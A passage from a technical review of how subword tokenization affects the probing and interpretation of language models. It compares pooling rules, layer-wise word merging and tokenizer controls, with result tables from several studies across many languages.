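| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT2-XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Position encoding represents the order of a model's input. Rotary encoding rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position, so their dot product varies with the distance between two pieces. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to this distance. Models with learned absolute positions add a trained position vector to each piece's embedding, which encodes distance only indirectly.

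In Busigin and Pinter's summary, two-piece words take one to five layers in models with rotary encoding and five to ten in models with learned absolute positions. No other property they compared, such as size or training data, divides the models this way. For example, GPT-J-6B and OPT-6.7B have the same tokenizer and a similar size, but GPT-J-6B reaches the threshold at layer 1 and OPT-6.7B at layer 10. This is a correlation across twelve models that differ in several respects, however. Training two models that differ only in position encoding would be a much stronger test.

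They propose, but have not tested, that a head with access to relative positions can pick out the preceding piece immediately, while a model with learned absolute positions first has to work out the distance over several layers. GPT-2's weights complicate this account slightly, because Kamoda and colleagues found that its learned position vectors already favor nearby pieces in the first layer, whatever those pieces are. If the explanation is right, the early layers must have information about distance but lack the precision to pick out the preceding piece.

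Words with more pieces need more layers, but the increase levels off. In Llama2-7B, the threshold is layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces pass on information from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states of all middle pieces at layer 2, canonicity fell by 9% in three-piece words and by 21% in five-piece words, even though the pieces were the same in both runs.

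These depths are lower limits for an analyst who wants to read the word from the hidden state. The later layers still run after patching, so a threshold at layer 2 means that they can build the word from the patched vector, even though that vector may not resemble the word yet. In the same model, repetition worked best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and the vectors matched the whole word's embedding most closely at around layer 15.

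### When the last piece can stand for the word

In a causal model, the activation at the last piece therefore represents a familiar word well from the layer where the word becomes readable until the later layers start predicting the next piece. In Llama2-7B, this range is roughly layers 5 to 20. It probably starts later in models with learned absolute positions, so an analyst who compares two models at the same layer may be comparing one that has already combined the word's pieces with one that has not.

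But the last piece can also fail completely. "Advanced" is a single piece in Llama 2's vocabulary. When Busigin and Pinter split it into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions hardly changed. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the likely continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". They list other words for which the split makes a large difference:

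| word | good split | canonicity | bad split | canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 |
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 |

A split that makes grammatical sense can thus still fail. "Show" + "n" fails even though it separates the verb from its ending, while the arbitrary "sh" + "own" works. Very short last pieces seem risky, perhaps because a single letter can begin so many other words. If an analyst used the hidden state at "n" as the vector for "shown", a probe might fail to find the verb's tense even though the model handles "shown" easily as a single piece.

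It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary text, because a tokenizer would not normally split any of these words. The words it does split, such as technical terms and rare names, have no unsplit form to compare them with, so Busigin and Pinter leave open whether their two-step mechanism applies to such words.

A probe might offer an early check of how well a model has merged a word's pieces. The probe is the direction between the average hidden states of the best-merged and worst-merged fifths of the words tested. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle 60% of words made the task easier, and nobody has shown that the probe works for naturally split words. An analyst could use a low score as a reason to inspect a word or to repeat the analysis without it.

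All of this evidence on mechanisms comes from English. Kaplan and colleagues tested both naturally and artificially split words, but their method recovered only 16% of the words they tried in Arabic, compared with 72.9% for English Wikipedia text. Mehta and colleagues covered fourteen languages, including Gujarati, Odia and Burmese. They found that methods based on merged representations worked less well in languages the model doesn't officially support, where they suspect the hidden states are weaker, and that the gains were smaller in smaller models. Their tests show that merged representations exist outside English, but not that the same heads and layers produce them.

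The last piece is therefore least reliable where tokenizers split words most. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Odia text into almost ten times as many pieces as its English translation, so an analyst working on Odia would depend on merging for nearly every word. The analyst could first run the repetition test on a sample of words to check whether the last piece is usable.

### What a word-level attention map hides

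An analysis that leaves out the diagonal of the word-level matrix also leaves out the attention from "or" to "po". In layers 1 and 2 of Llama2-7B, the model uses this attention to begin merging the word's pieces.

The fall in these weights after layer 2 can also look like a change in how words relate to each other. In the causal version of the earlier example, "##izer" puts 0.125 on "the", 0.75 on "token" and 0.125 on itself. If the weight on "token" falls by 90% in a later layer and the other two stay in proportion, each rises to about 0.46. In a word-level map based on the last piece's row, "tokenizer" seems to attend almost four times as much to "the", although the balance between "the" and "##izer" has not changed. An unsplit word would show no such increase, so comparing split and unsplit words layer by layer would reveal the problem.

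Some of the merging isn't visible even in the piece-level attention matrix. The layer 1 attention patterns for "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" can be nearly identical even though only one of the words merges, because the difference lies in the value vectors and in what the feed-forward block does with them. In longer words, information from the first piece can also reach the last through the pieces between them, so the first piece may still matter when the direct attention weight between the two is low.

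Summing attention columns causes a related problem in later layers. The total attention that "Layla" receives includes the weights on "L", "ay" and "la", but once the model has merged the pieces, only "la" is likely to represent the whole name. A head that attends to "la" may be using the representation of the whole name, while one that attends to "L" may be doing something else, and the sum doesn't distinguish them. For causal models, it is therefore worth keeping the weight on the last piece separately, alongside the word's total.

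## How pooling changes probing results

Pooling rules matter only if they change what a researcher concludes from a probe. Most published comparisons of these rules used bidirectional models released between 2018 and 2020. The comparisons still show how large the effect can be and when it occurs, although few people now study those models for their own sake.

### Nine rules on the same hidden states

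Ács and colleagues tested nine pooling rules on multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Finnish, French, German, Japanese and Korean. They kept both models frozen, took the hidden states from layer 6, and trained a small classifier on them three times with different random seeds. The tests were 14 morphology tasks, part-of-speech tagging and finding names in text. Each morphology task, such as identifying the case of a Finnish noun, had 2,000 training sentences and 200 test sentences, with one target word per sentence. No target word appeared in both sets.

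The table shows some of the scores for multilingual BERT, in percent. "Mix" is the trained mix of the first and last pieces, and "last two" joins the vectors of the last two pieces.

| task | first | last | mean | learned attention | LSTM | mix | max | sum | last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish noun case | 33.0 | 90.7 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Czech adjective gender | 41.5 | 77.1 | 63.0 | 75.6 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 74.0 |
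| English verb form | 83.7 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 87.2 |
| Arabic noun case | 76.5 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| Korean part of speech | 84.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Finnish part of speech | 90.1 | 90.2 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| English names | 91.0 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 90.7 |

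A probe on one layer of multilingual BERT identifies the right one of 12 Finnish cases for 90.7% of nouns when it uses each noun's last subword piece, but for only a third when it uses the first. An analyst who used only the first piece would conclude that the model represents Finnish case poorly. For English names, the best and worst pooling rules differ by only 0.6 points.

Multilingual BERT averages 72.0% across the 14 morphology tasks with the first piece, 84.8% with the mean, 87.0% with the last piece and 87.5% with learned attention. The first piece is clearly the worst choice for morphology, but the ranking of the others is less certain. On Finnish case, for example, the last piece and learned attention differ by 3.2 points, or about six of the 200 test words. Ács and colleagues found that learned attention did best overall, but its lead was statistically significant over only a few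 of the other rules.

The scores also depend on how much the probe learns. The mix could have matched the last piece by giving the first piece a weight of 0, but it scored 4.5 points lower on Czech adjectives. The LSTM did best on part-of-speech tagging but only moderately well on morphology. Ács and colleagues suspect it has too many parameters for the morphology tasks. The amount of training data may also matter, because the morphology tasks have one labelled word per sentence, while tagging has a label for every word.

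### The share of split words

Pooling affects only split words, apart from indirect effects on how the probe is trained. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer left just 4.0% of the target words whole in the morphology tests, but it leaves about 86% of words whole in ordinary English text. The morphology scores are therefore close to scores for split words alone, and the choice of pooling rule would matter much less in running text.

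If two pooling rules differ by $D$ points on split words and do equally well on the rest, their overall scores differ by $sD$, where $s$ is the share of split words. For English verb forms, the gap between using the first piece and using the last is 7.5 points. If nearly all of those verbs were split, the same gap on split words in ordinary English text, where $s$ is 0.143, would change the overall score by only about 1.1 points.

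The formula can also convert an overall difference into the difference on split words. In English part-of-speech tagging, the first piece scores 95.5% overall and the last 95.7%, which corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 points on split words. In Korean, where the tokenizer splits 75.7% of words, the overall gap of 8.8 points corresponds to 11.6 points on split words. A study that reports only overall accuracy can make pooling seem harmless because its language has few split words.

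### Endings, layers and prefixes

The results for morphology make sense because most of the languages tested mark inflection at the end of the word. For example, the Finnish word "talossa" ("in the house") has the case ending "-ssa". Such endings are also why learned attention usually gave the last piece the highest weight, although nothing in its design favors the end of a word.

In Finnish part-of-speech tagging, the first and last pieces score only 0.1 points apart, even though the tokenizer splits about two thirds of Finnish words. The first piece's vector is therefore generally informative. It can show that a word is a noun, but it contains much less information about the noun's case. Averaging can also weaken the information in an ending. For the gender of Czech adjectives, the mean scores 14 points below the last piece.

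In a bidirectional model, attention can carry information from a word's ending to its first piece, so we would expect the accuracy gap between the first and last pieces to shrink in higher layers. For Finnish case, accuracy with the last piece was up to eight times that with the first in the lower layers, but less than three times in layer 6. For names, the two pieces differed noticeably only in the first few layers.

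The size of the reported effect therefore depends on the choice of layer 6, and the argument for that layer is weak. Ács and colleagues calculated an "expected layer" for each task by averaging the layer numbers, weighted by accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}(L) = \frac{\sum_i i A_i}{\sum_i A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy at layer $i$. The result was nearly always close to 6. But with layers numbered from 0 to 12, equal accuracy in every layer gives exactly 6. Even if accuracy rose steadily from 50% at the bottom to 98% at the top, the formula would give 6.8, although layer 12 would be the best. Layer 6 is a reasonable middle layer, but an analyst who used a higher one would probably find smaller differences between the rules.

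Arabic noun case is the only morphology task where the first piece did better than the last. The difference was about three points in both models. Ács and colleagues suggest that modern Arabic often drops case endings, so the probe has to rely on context, and the first piece is closest to a preceding preposition. They consider their sample too small to confirm this.

The advantage of the last piece may not extend to languages that put more inflection at the beginning of a word. Swahili, for example, marks the subject and tense of a verb with prefixes. The study includes no strongly prefixing language because suitable data was unavailable, but it names Swahili and Indonesian as candidates for further tests.

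### Event detection across languages

The best piece also depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa on English to find words that describe events, such as "attacked", and tested it on eight other languages without further training. They compared five pooling rules on the last layer, including the weighting by rarity described earlier, and averaged each score over four random seeds.

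The table gives some of their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows show models trained in the test language.

| training → test language | pieces per event word | first | last | mean | rarity | learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 1.5 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 69.9 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| English → Arabic | 2.1 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
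| English → Korean | 2.6 | 65.4 | 40.4 | 52.9 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| English → Turkish | 1.7 | 59.5 | 47.9 | 52.2 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| English → Polish | 2.1 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.0 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 2.1 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 61.1 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Korean → Korean | 2.6 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 |

The last subword piece is useful for morphology but is the worst choice for identifying event types in Korean and Turkish. An event's type depends mainly on the stem, which comes first in most of these languages. In Arabic, where the stem often comes later, the first piece does worst.

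A further experiment supports this explanation. Agarwal and colleagues took the model trained on the first pieces of English words and, without retraining it, gave the classifier the first piece that overlapped each Arabic word's stem. The score rose from 42.0 to 54.4 in the Arabic test above and from 59.6 to 76.9 in another Arabic test. The classifier had learned to use stems, but the first-piece rule had been giving it other parts of the Arabic words.

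The choice of pooling rule matters much less when the training and test languages are the same. For Arabic, the gap between the best and worst rules is 16.0 points after training on English but 2.5 after training on Arabic. For Korean, it falls from 25.0 to 3.3. This is probably because, as with BERT's name tagger, training also changes the model, so the model can collect the relevant information wherever the pooling rule will use it.

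The number of pieces does not fully predict how much the rule matters. Polish and Arabic event words have the same average number of pieces, but the rules differ by only 2.1 points in Polish. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that endings which vary with the stem, as in Polish, keep more of the stem's meaning in their vectors. Turkish endings are more independent. The "-m" in "yedim" ("I ate") attaches to many nouns and verbs, so its vector may contain little about eating. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test the vectors directly.

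Across all the tests, learned attention had the highest average, 68.1, followed by rarity weighting with 67.3, the first piece with 66.0, the mean with 64.5 and the last piece with 63.7. Rarity weighting did almost as well as learned attention even though it doesn't learn its weights from event labels. But rare pieces aren't always the most informative, and for Korean, rarity weighting scored 11 points below the first piece.

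### Word similarity

Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, tested whether split words have worse representations of meaning. They represented each split word by the mean of its pieces, a mean weighted by the length of each piece, or the longest piece alone. For each word, they averaged its vectors over ten sentences. They measured the cosine similarity of word pairs and compared it with a similarity score from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

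The table shows Spearman correlations for BERT at the layer the researchers chose as best for each entry. It lists words with one meaning in WordNet separately from words with several.

| words | neither word split | both split, mean | both split, weighted by length | both split, longest piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nouns, one meaning | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| verbs, one meaning | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
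| nouns, several meanings | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| verbs, several meanings | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Of these rules, taking the mean works best for split words, and using the longest piece is clearly worse. Correlations are usually lower for split words than for whole ones, except for nouns with several meanings. Split words are also rarer, so Garí Soler and colleagues repeated the test on words of similar frequency. For nouns with one meaning, the correlation was 0.52 when neither word was split and 0.44 when both were, so frequency does not explain the whole difference.

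All these comparisons depend on the WordNet score, which is a rough measure of similarity. Its correlation with human judgments of nouns was 0.55 to 0.64 on three standard datasets but 0.24 on a dataset of rare words, although the human judgments in that dataset are inconsistent. Some of the lower correlations for split words may therefore come from the WordNet score being less reliable for those words.

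A longer piece is not necessarily more informative. When Garí Soler and colleagues left out one piece of each split word, BERT usually did better without the first piece than without the last, even though the first is often the longest. For pairs of split nouns, each with a single meaning and few pieces, the correlation was 0.42 without the first piece and 0.37 without the last. The test used only words without prefixes or suffixes, so suffixes cannot explain the result.

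In the lower layers, similarity scores were worse for most types of split word than for whole words, but the split-word scores improved more in higher layers. The best layer often differed between split and whole words, so comparing them at a single layer can put one group at a disadvantage.

### Higher similarity between split words

In all four models that Garí Soler and colleagues tested, pairs of split words had a higher average cosine similarity than other pairs, although the WordNet scores did not differ. So a cosine that is high for two whole words can be typical for two split words.

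Averaging could produce part of this effect. Suppose that every piece vector is the sum of a common vector $m$ and an independent part with average squared length $r$. For two different words with $k$ pieces each, the cosine similarity of the mean vectors is then roughly

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + r/k}.$$

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces shrinks the part that is independent across pieces but leaves the part common to all vectors unchanged, so words split into more pieces look more similar to each other. If two unsplit words have a similarity of 0.44, two words of two pieces each would have a similarity of 0.61, and two words of three pieces each would have 0.70, even if their meanings were unrelated. The pieces of a real word are not independent, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

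Averaging can't explain everything, though. Pairs with one split word tended to have the lowest similarity in the study, but the formula puts them in between, at about 0.52 in this example. CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector per word from its characters, also gave higher similarities to pairs that BERT's tokenizer would split. CharacterBERT has no pieces to average, so something about the words themselves, perhaps their rarity, must contribute.

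The higher similarities can distort the results of a probe that relies on them. Garí Soler and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from cosine similarity whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They trained it only on pairs in which neither word was split. BERT seemed to do better on split words, with 75% accuracy compared with 70% on whole words.

However, 269 of the 366 pairs of split words had the same meaning, so always answering "same" would have been right 73% of the time. The classifier recognized only 18 of the 97 pairs with different meanings. When the researchers balanced the two answers, accuracy on split words fell to 57%. The cosine threshold learned on whole words was too low for split words, and the imbalance made this hard to see.

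### Causal models

In causal models, the last piece is the usual choice. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026), which probes models for knowledge of pronunciation, describes the last piece of the input as a common starting point for such work. Few studies directly compare pooling rules for single words, so there are often no results from other rules to compare with those based on the last piece.

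Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used the last piece of each split word to probe 25 models, most of them causal, in six languages. Separate probes predicted a word's inflection and its lexeme, the dictionary word behind forms such as "walk" and "walked". Linear probes predicted inflection with accuracy above 0.9 at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it was 0.8 to 0.9. Lexeme accuracy started high but fell in later layers, most of all in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

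Li and Subramani conclude that models preserve inflection but gradually lose information about the word's identity. The pooling rule could have contributed to both findings, because the last piece of a split word often contains an inflectional ending and little of the stem. We expect the largest effect in Turkish, which has long chains of suffixes.

Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since lexeme accuracy also fell in English, where most words are single pieces. Repeating the Turkish analysis with the mean of each word's pieces, or with unsplit words only, would show how much of the drop comes from using the last piece. Li and Subramani note that their pooling choice may not be the best for every model.

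Studies that do compare rules on causal models mostly pool over whole passages. The largest, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026; not the Agarwal of the event detection study), compares 19 rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using 17 concepts such as academic tone or hedging. Most passages have 300 to 500 pieces.

The best pooling rule, a hierarchical one based on windows of text, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last piece. The difference is small partly because every rule detected six of the concepts well. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule was ahead by 0.042 to 0.113. Changing how the concept's direction was computed from the pooled vectors had a larger average effect, about 0.15.

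The first piece was among the weakest choices, as expected in a causal model. Frequency-based weighting was also among the weakest, although weighting by rarity had done well in event detection. A rare piece of a word is often part of the stem, but a rare word in a passage may have nothing to do with the passage's tone.

Averaging isn't always better than using the last piece, even for passages. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compares the two on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Linear probes that used the mean performed no better and were less stable. Neither study can settle which rule is best for words, because the last piece of a long passage may be far from the relevant text, while the last piece of a word comes right after the others.

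### Fitting at one position and scoring at another

A probe can also fail because the analyst fits it on one kind of vector and applies it to another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* on three causal models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters. They looked for hidden-state directions that separate true from false answers, or positive from negative reviews. A text's score is the dot product of such a direction with a hidden state.

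The baseline used directions fitted and scored on the last piece of each text. Maximum pooling kept these directions but took the highest score across all pieces of the text. Mean pooling used new directions fitted on the averaged hidden states. The table shows how the AUROC changed.

| concept | model | AUROC, last piece | change with maximum | change with mean, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
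| truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The maximum was significantly worse in all six cases. The mean was significantly worse in two of the truthfulness tests, and its small gains on sentiment were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As Sadeghi and Becker note, only the maximum used directions fitted at a different position, so we can't conclude that maximum pooling is generally bad. Hidden states at earlier pieces can have different averages and vary in different ways, so a direction that works at the end of a text may not work elsewhere.

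The same can happen within a single word. Suppose a probe fitted on last pieces scores them 1 in plural nouns and −1 in singular nouns, and scores every earlier piece 3. The last piece's score separates the two groups perfectly. With the maximum, every split noun scores 3, so the probe can't distinguish singular from plural. If the earlier pieces scored −3 instead, the maximum would work as well as the last piece. The result therefore depends on scores at positions the probe was not fitted on.

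Averaging the scores from the same probe doesn't solve the problem. A two-piece plural noun would score 2 and a two-piece singular noun 1, but an unsplit plural noun would also score 1, so no single threshold could separate singular from plural nouns. Fitting a new probe on the averaged vectors might help, because training could find a direction in which the earlier pieces matter less.

An analyst who wants to detect a property anywhere in a word should therefore fit the probe on pieces from every position. Sadeghi and Becker did not do this, so it is not known whether it would make the maximum competitive.

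## Comparing models that split words differently

Two models usually have different tokenizers, among other differences. Ács and colleagues compared the tokenizers of multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa on the 2,800 words in their morphology test sets. The two tokenizers produced identical pieces for only 58 words, 51 of which neither tokenizer splits. The first pieces matched for 45.5% of the words and the last pieces for 44.7%. If an analyst represents every word by its last piece, then for more than half of these words the two models' probes receive vectors for different strings.

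### Piece counts in nine languages

The tokenizers also differ in how many words they split. The last column of the table gives the share of words for which XLM-RoBERTa's start symbol is a separate piece.

| language | words split, BERT (%) | words split, XLM-R (%) | pieces per word, BERT | pieces per word, XLM-R | separate start symbol, XLM-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.3 | 16.9 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
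| French | 22.4 | 28.7 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| German | 30.6 | 29.7 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.3 |
| Japanese | 43.0 | 94.6 | 1.60 | 2.25 | 92.9 |
| Arabic | 48.9 | 35.0 | 1.95 | 1.49 | 3.4 |
| Czech | 53.0 | 45.2 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | 53.5 | 88.5 | 1.58 | 2.13 | 86.6 |
| Finnish | 67.3 | 53.0 | 2.32 | 1.86 | 2.3 |
| Korean | 75.7 | 67.3 | 2.44 | 2.16 | 9.0 |

Tokenizers with the same average number of pieces per word can still split words differently. Multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa both average 1.25 pieces per English word, but XLM-RoBERTa splits more words into fewer pieces each. If a tokenizer averages $c$ pieces per word and splits a fraction $s$ of words, each split word has an average of $1 + (c-1)/s$ pieces, which is 2.75 for multilingual BERT and 2.48 for XLM-RoBERTa.

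If we leave out start symbols that stand alone, XLM-RoBERTa has about 1.32 pieces per Japanese word, fewer than multilingual BERT's 1.60. When those symbols are counted, XLM-RoBERTa seems to split more than twice as many Japanese words as multilingual BERT, and nearly all of this comes from the start symbol. For Chinese, the same correction gives 1.26 pieces per word for XLM-RoBERTa and 1.58 for multilingual BERT.

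The first piece of a Japanese word is text in multilingual BERT but usually an empty marker in XLM-RoBERTa, and this difference can reverse the models' ranking. On Japanese part-of-speech tagging, XLM-RoBERTa leads by 96.6% to 95.9% with the last piece, but multilingual BERT leads by 95.7% to 95.2% with the first. On Chinese, the models tie at 95.3% with the last piece, and XLM-RoBERTa falls 2.7 points behind with the first. XLM-RoBERTa still scores this well with the first piece because it is bidirectional, so the marker's representation can include information from the rest of the word. Using the first piece that contains text avoids the mismatch.

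### Rankings that depend on the pooling rule

Rankings can change even when both models' pieces contain ordinary text. The table shows both models' accuracy on German noun case under each of the nine pooling rules. The last column averages the differences over all 14 morphology tasks.

| rule | German noun case, BERT (%) | German noun case, XLM-R (%) | XLM-R's average lead, 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
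| first | 63.2 | 64.7 | 2.8 |
| last | 77.7 | 71.8 | 0.3 |
| last two | 72.0 | 70.8 | 1.2 |
| mix of first and last | 75.3 | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| mean | 75.3 | 74.2 | 1.8 |
| sum | 74.0 | 74.2 | 2.7 |
| maximum | 74.5 | 75.0 | 2.9 |
| learned attention | 77.0 | 71.3 | 0.7 |
| LSTM | 74.0 | 73.7 | 1.0 |

Multilingual BERT is 5.9 points ahead on German case when the last piece represents each word, but 2.0 points behind when a trained mix of the first and last pieces does. A researcher who tried only one of these rules would not see that the choice of rule changes which model scores higher.

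This reversal could be due to chance, however. A difference of 2.0 points is only four of the 200 test words. For an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 200}$, or 3.1 points, and for the difference between two independent scores it is 4.3 points. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so a paired comparison of their answers could be more precise, but it would need more than the published averages. Retraining the probe also adds variation. Ács and colleagues state only that the standard deviation over three random seeds stayed below 6 points in the morphology tests.

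The averages over 14 tasks are more reliable. XLM-RoBERTa leads under every pooling rule, by 0.3 to 2.9 points, but Ács and colleagues found the lead significant only for the maximum and the sum. With the first piece, the lead is about as large, at 2.8 points, but less even across tasks, and Finnish noun case alone contributes 1.2 of those points. XLM-RoBERTa is probably slightly better at morphology, by an amount that depends on the pooling rule. Ács and colleagues suggest that its pieces are closer to meaningful parts of words. That may be right, but the models were also trained on different text, multilingual BERT on Wikipedia and XLM-RoBERTa on a web crawl.

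Some rankings hold under every pooling rule. Multilingual BERT is better at finding names in all nine languages under all nine rules, and its smallest lead is 1.1 points. Pooling cannot explain this result, but the training text might, because the test sentences come from Wikipedia, as does Multilingual BERT's training text. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three pooling strategies, which is an easy way to check whether a ranking depends on the pooling rule.

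### Differences that remain at word level

Converting pieces to words gives two models' attention matrices the same rows and columns, but the models still processed different sequences of pieces. Suppose model A keeps "tokenizer" whole in "the tokenizer works" and model B splits it into "token", "iz" and "er". Model A then processes three pieces, while model B processes five.

If both models spread their attention evenly, the sum-mean rule gives "tokenizer" 0.33 in model A and 0.60 in model B. Dividing by the even share corrects this difference, as it does within a single model. The other differences arise while the model runs, so no merging rule can remove them.

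One of them is sequence length. At the rates in the first table, a Finnish sentence of 20 words has about 46 pieces in multilingual BERT and 37 in XLM-RoBERTa, so each attention head in multilingual BERT divides its total weight of 1 among more positions. Both models accept at most 512 pieces, which in a long Finnish document is about 220 words for multilingual BERT and 275 for XLM-RoBERTa. The same word may therefore have less context in one model than in the other.

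Splitting words differently also changes the distances between them. The distance from "works" to "the" is two positions in model A and four in model B. A head that always attends two positions back from "works" therefore attends to "the" in model A but to part of "tokenizer" in model B, so the same mechanism links different words. Under ALiBi's distance penalty, a head with a slope of 0.5 lowers the score for "the" by 1 in model A and by 2 in model B. This difference alone reduces the exponentiated score for "the" in model B to $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its value in model A, before the softmax normalizes the row.

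Models also need more layers to merge words with more pieces, so model A may have a usable vector for "tokenizer" several layers before model B. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compares probes on mT5, which uses subword pieces, and ByT5, which reads bytes. Their average accuracies look similar at the last layer, but mT5's embedding layer contains more information about morphology, as we would expect, since a piece can be a whole suffix and a byte is at most one letter. This difference in tokenization would favor mT5 in a comparison at an early layer.

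It is better to compare curves over all layers, or layers at which both models have finished merging subwords into words. Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl also had to choose a layer for their method of replacing tokenizers. Their results improved as they matched the attention of later layers, levelled off in the middle of the model and became slightly worse at the end. They connect the plateau with the formation of whole-word representations and recommend a layer a quarter to a third of the way up, such as layer 12 of 34 in Gemma 3 12B. This range is a reasonable starting point for comparisons too, though nobody has shown that it suits every model or language.

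### Controls on the words

Whether to control for the tokenizer depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for Finnish text can use the raw difference, because each model will run with its own tokenizer. Testing whether one architecture or training method represents syntax better requires separating its effect from the tokenizer's. Without that control, the 17-point gap between BERT and RoBERTa on direct objects, for example, is hard to interpret.

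The simplest control is to keep only words that every model leaves whole, so that each model has exactly one vector per word and no pooling is needed. In English, this keeps at least 68.8% of words for multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, because the two models split 14.3% and 16.9% of words, or at most 31.2% between them. In Korean, it keeps at most 24.3%. In the morphology tests, only the 51 words that both models leave whole would remain, fewer than four per task. The remaining words are mostly short and common, so the result is weak evidence about names, technical terms or rich inflection. Adding models shrinks the set further, and adding a byte-level model leaves only one-byte words such as "a".

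These words still appear in sentences where other words are split, so sequence lengths and distances still differ. Restricting the test to sentences without any split words would fix that, but if splits were independent, only $0.857^{20}$, or 4.6%, of 20-word English sentences would qualify under multilingual BERT's tokenizer alone.

Matching lets the analyst keep some split words by selecting words that have the same number of pieces in both models and balancing the frequency of split and unsplit words. The two tokenizers can still split a word at different points, so the last piece may be an ending in one model and half a stem in the other. Frequency is also hard to match exactly, because a word can be common in one model's training text and rare in the other's. Matching also discards the words that the tokenizers split most differently, and those words may explain the difference between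 the models.

A regression can use all the words. Let $y_{wA}$ be the score of word $w$ in model A and $k_{wA}$ its number of pieces there, and likewise for model B. The analyst can then fit

$$y_{wA} - y_{wB} = \alpha + \beta\,(k_{wA} - k_{wB}) + \varepsilon_w .$$

Here $\varepsilon_w$ is the part of the difference that the line doesn't explain. Because both models read the same word, the effects of its length and meaning cancel out unless the models respond to them differently. The constant $\alpha$ estimates how far model A is ahead on words with equal piece counts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 points and $\beta$ is −5, so each extra piece reduces model A's lead by 5 points. With the Finnish average difference of 0.46 pieces, model A would be 0.3 points behind overall, even though it is 2 points ahead on words with equal counts.

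This estimate assumes that every extra piece has the same effect. Going from one piece to two may matter much more than going from three to four, so treating each piece count as a separate category would be safer than fitting a straight line. A word that model A splits and model B does not was probably also rarer in the text used to train A's tokenizer, so $\beta$ mixes the effect of splitting with the effect of rarity.

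Piece count also captures only part of what distinguishes two tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 tokenizer measures, including several based on how compactly a tokenizer encodes text. None predicted benchmark scores consistently across languages, tasks and groups of models, and no pair of measures explained more than 9% of the variance. Benchmark scores are not word-level measurements, but the result is a reason not to treat one covariate as a full correction.

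Artificial splitting instead holds the word constant. The analyst takes words that both vocabularies contain whole and compares how much worse each model does when they are split. This separates the effect of splitting from that of rarity, which no selection of natural words can do. But it measures how a model handles splits that its tokenizer would not normally produce, and the earlier "show" + "n" example shows how much the exact split matters. Both models can receive the same split only if both vocabularies contain the pieces.

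Altering the text to change how it is split is a weaker version of this control, because different tokenizers split the altered text differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a misplaced space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). Multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits the altered phrase into "gün", "##s", "ay" and "##ısı", while Llama 3.2's splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The two models therefore receive different splits as well as a typo.

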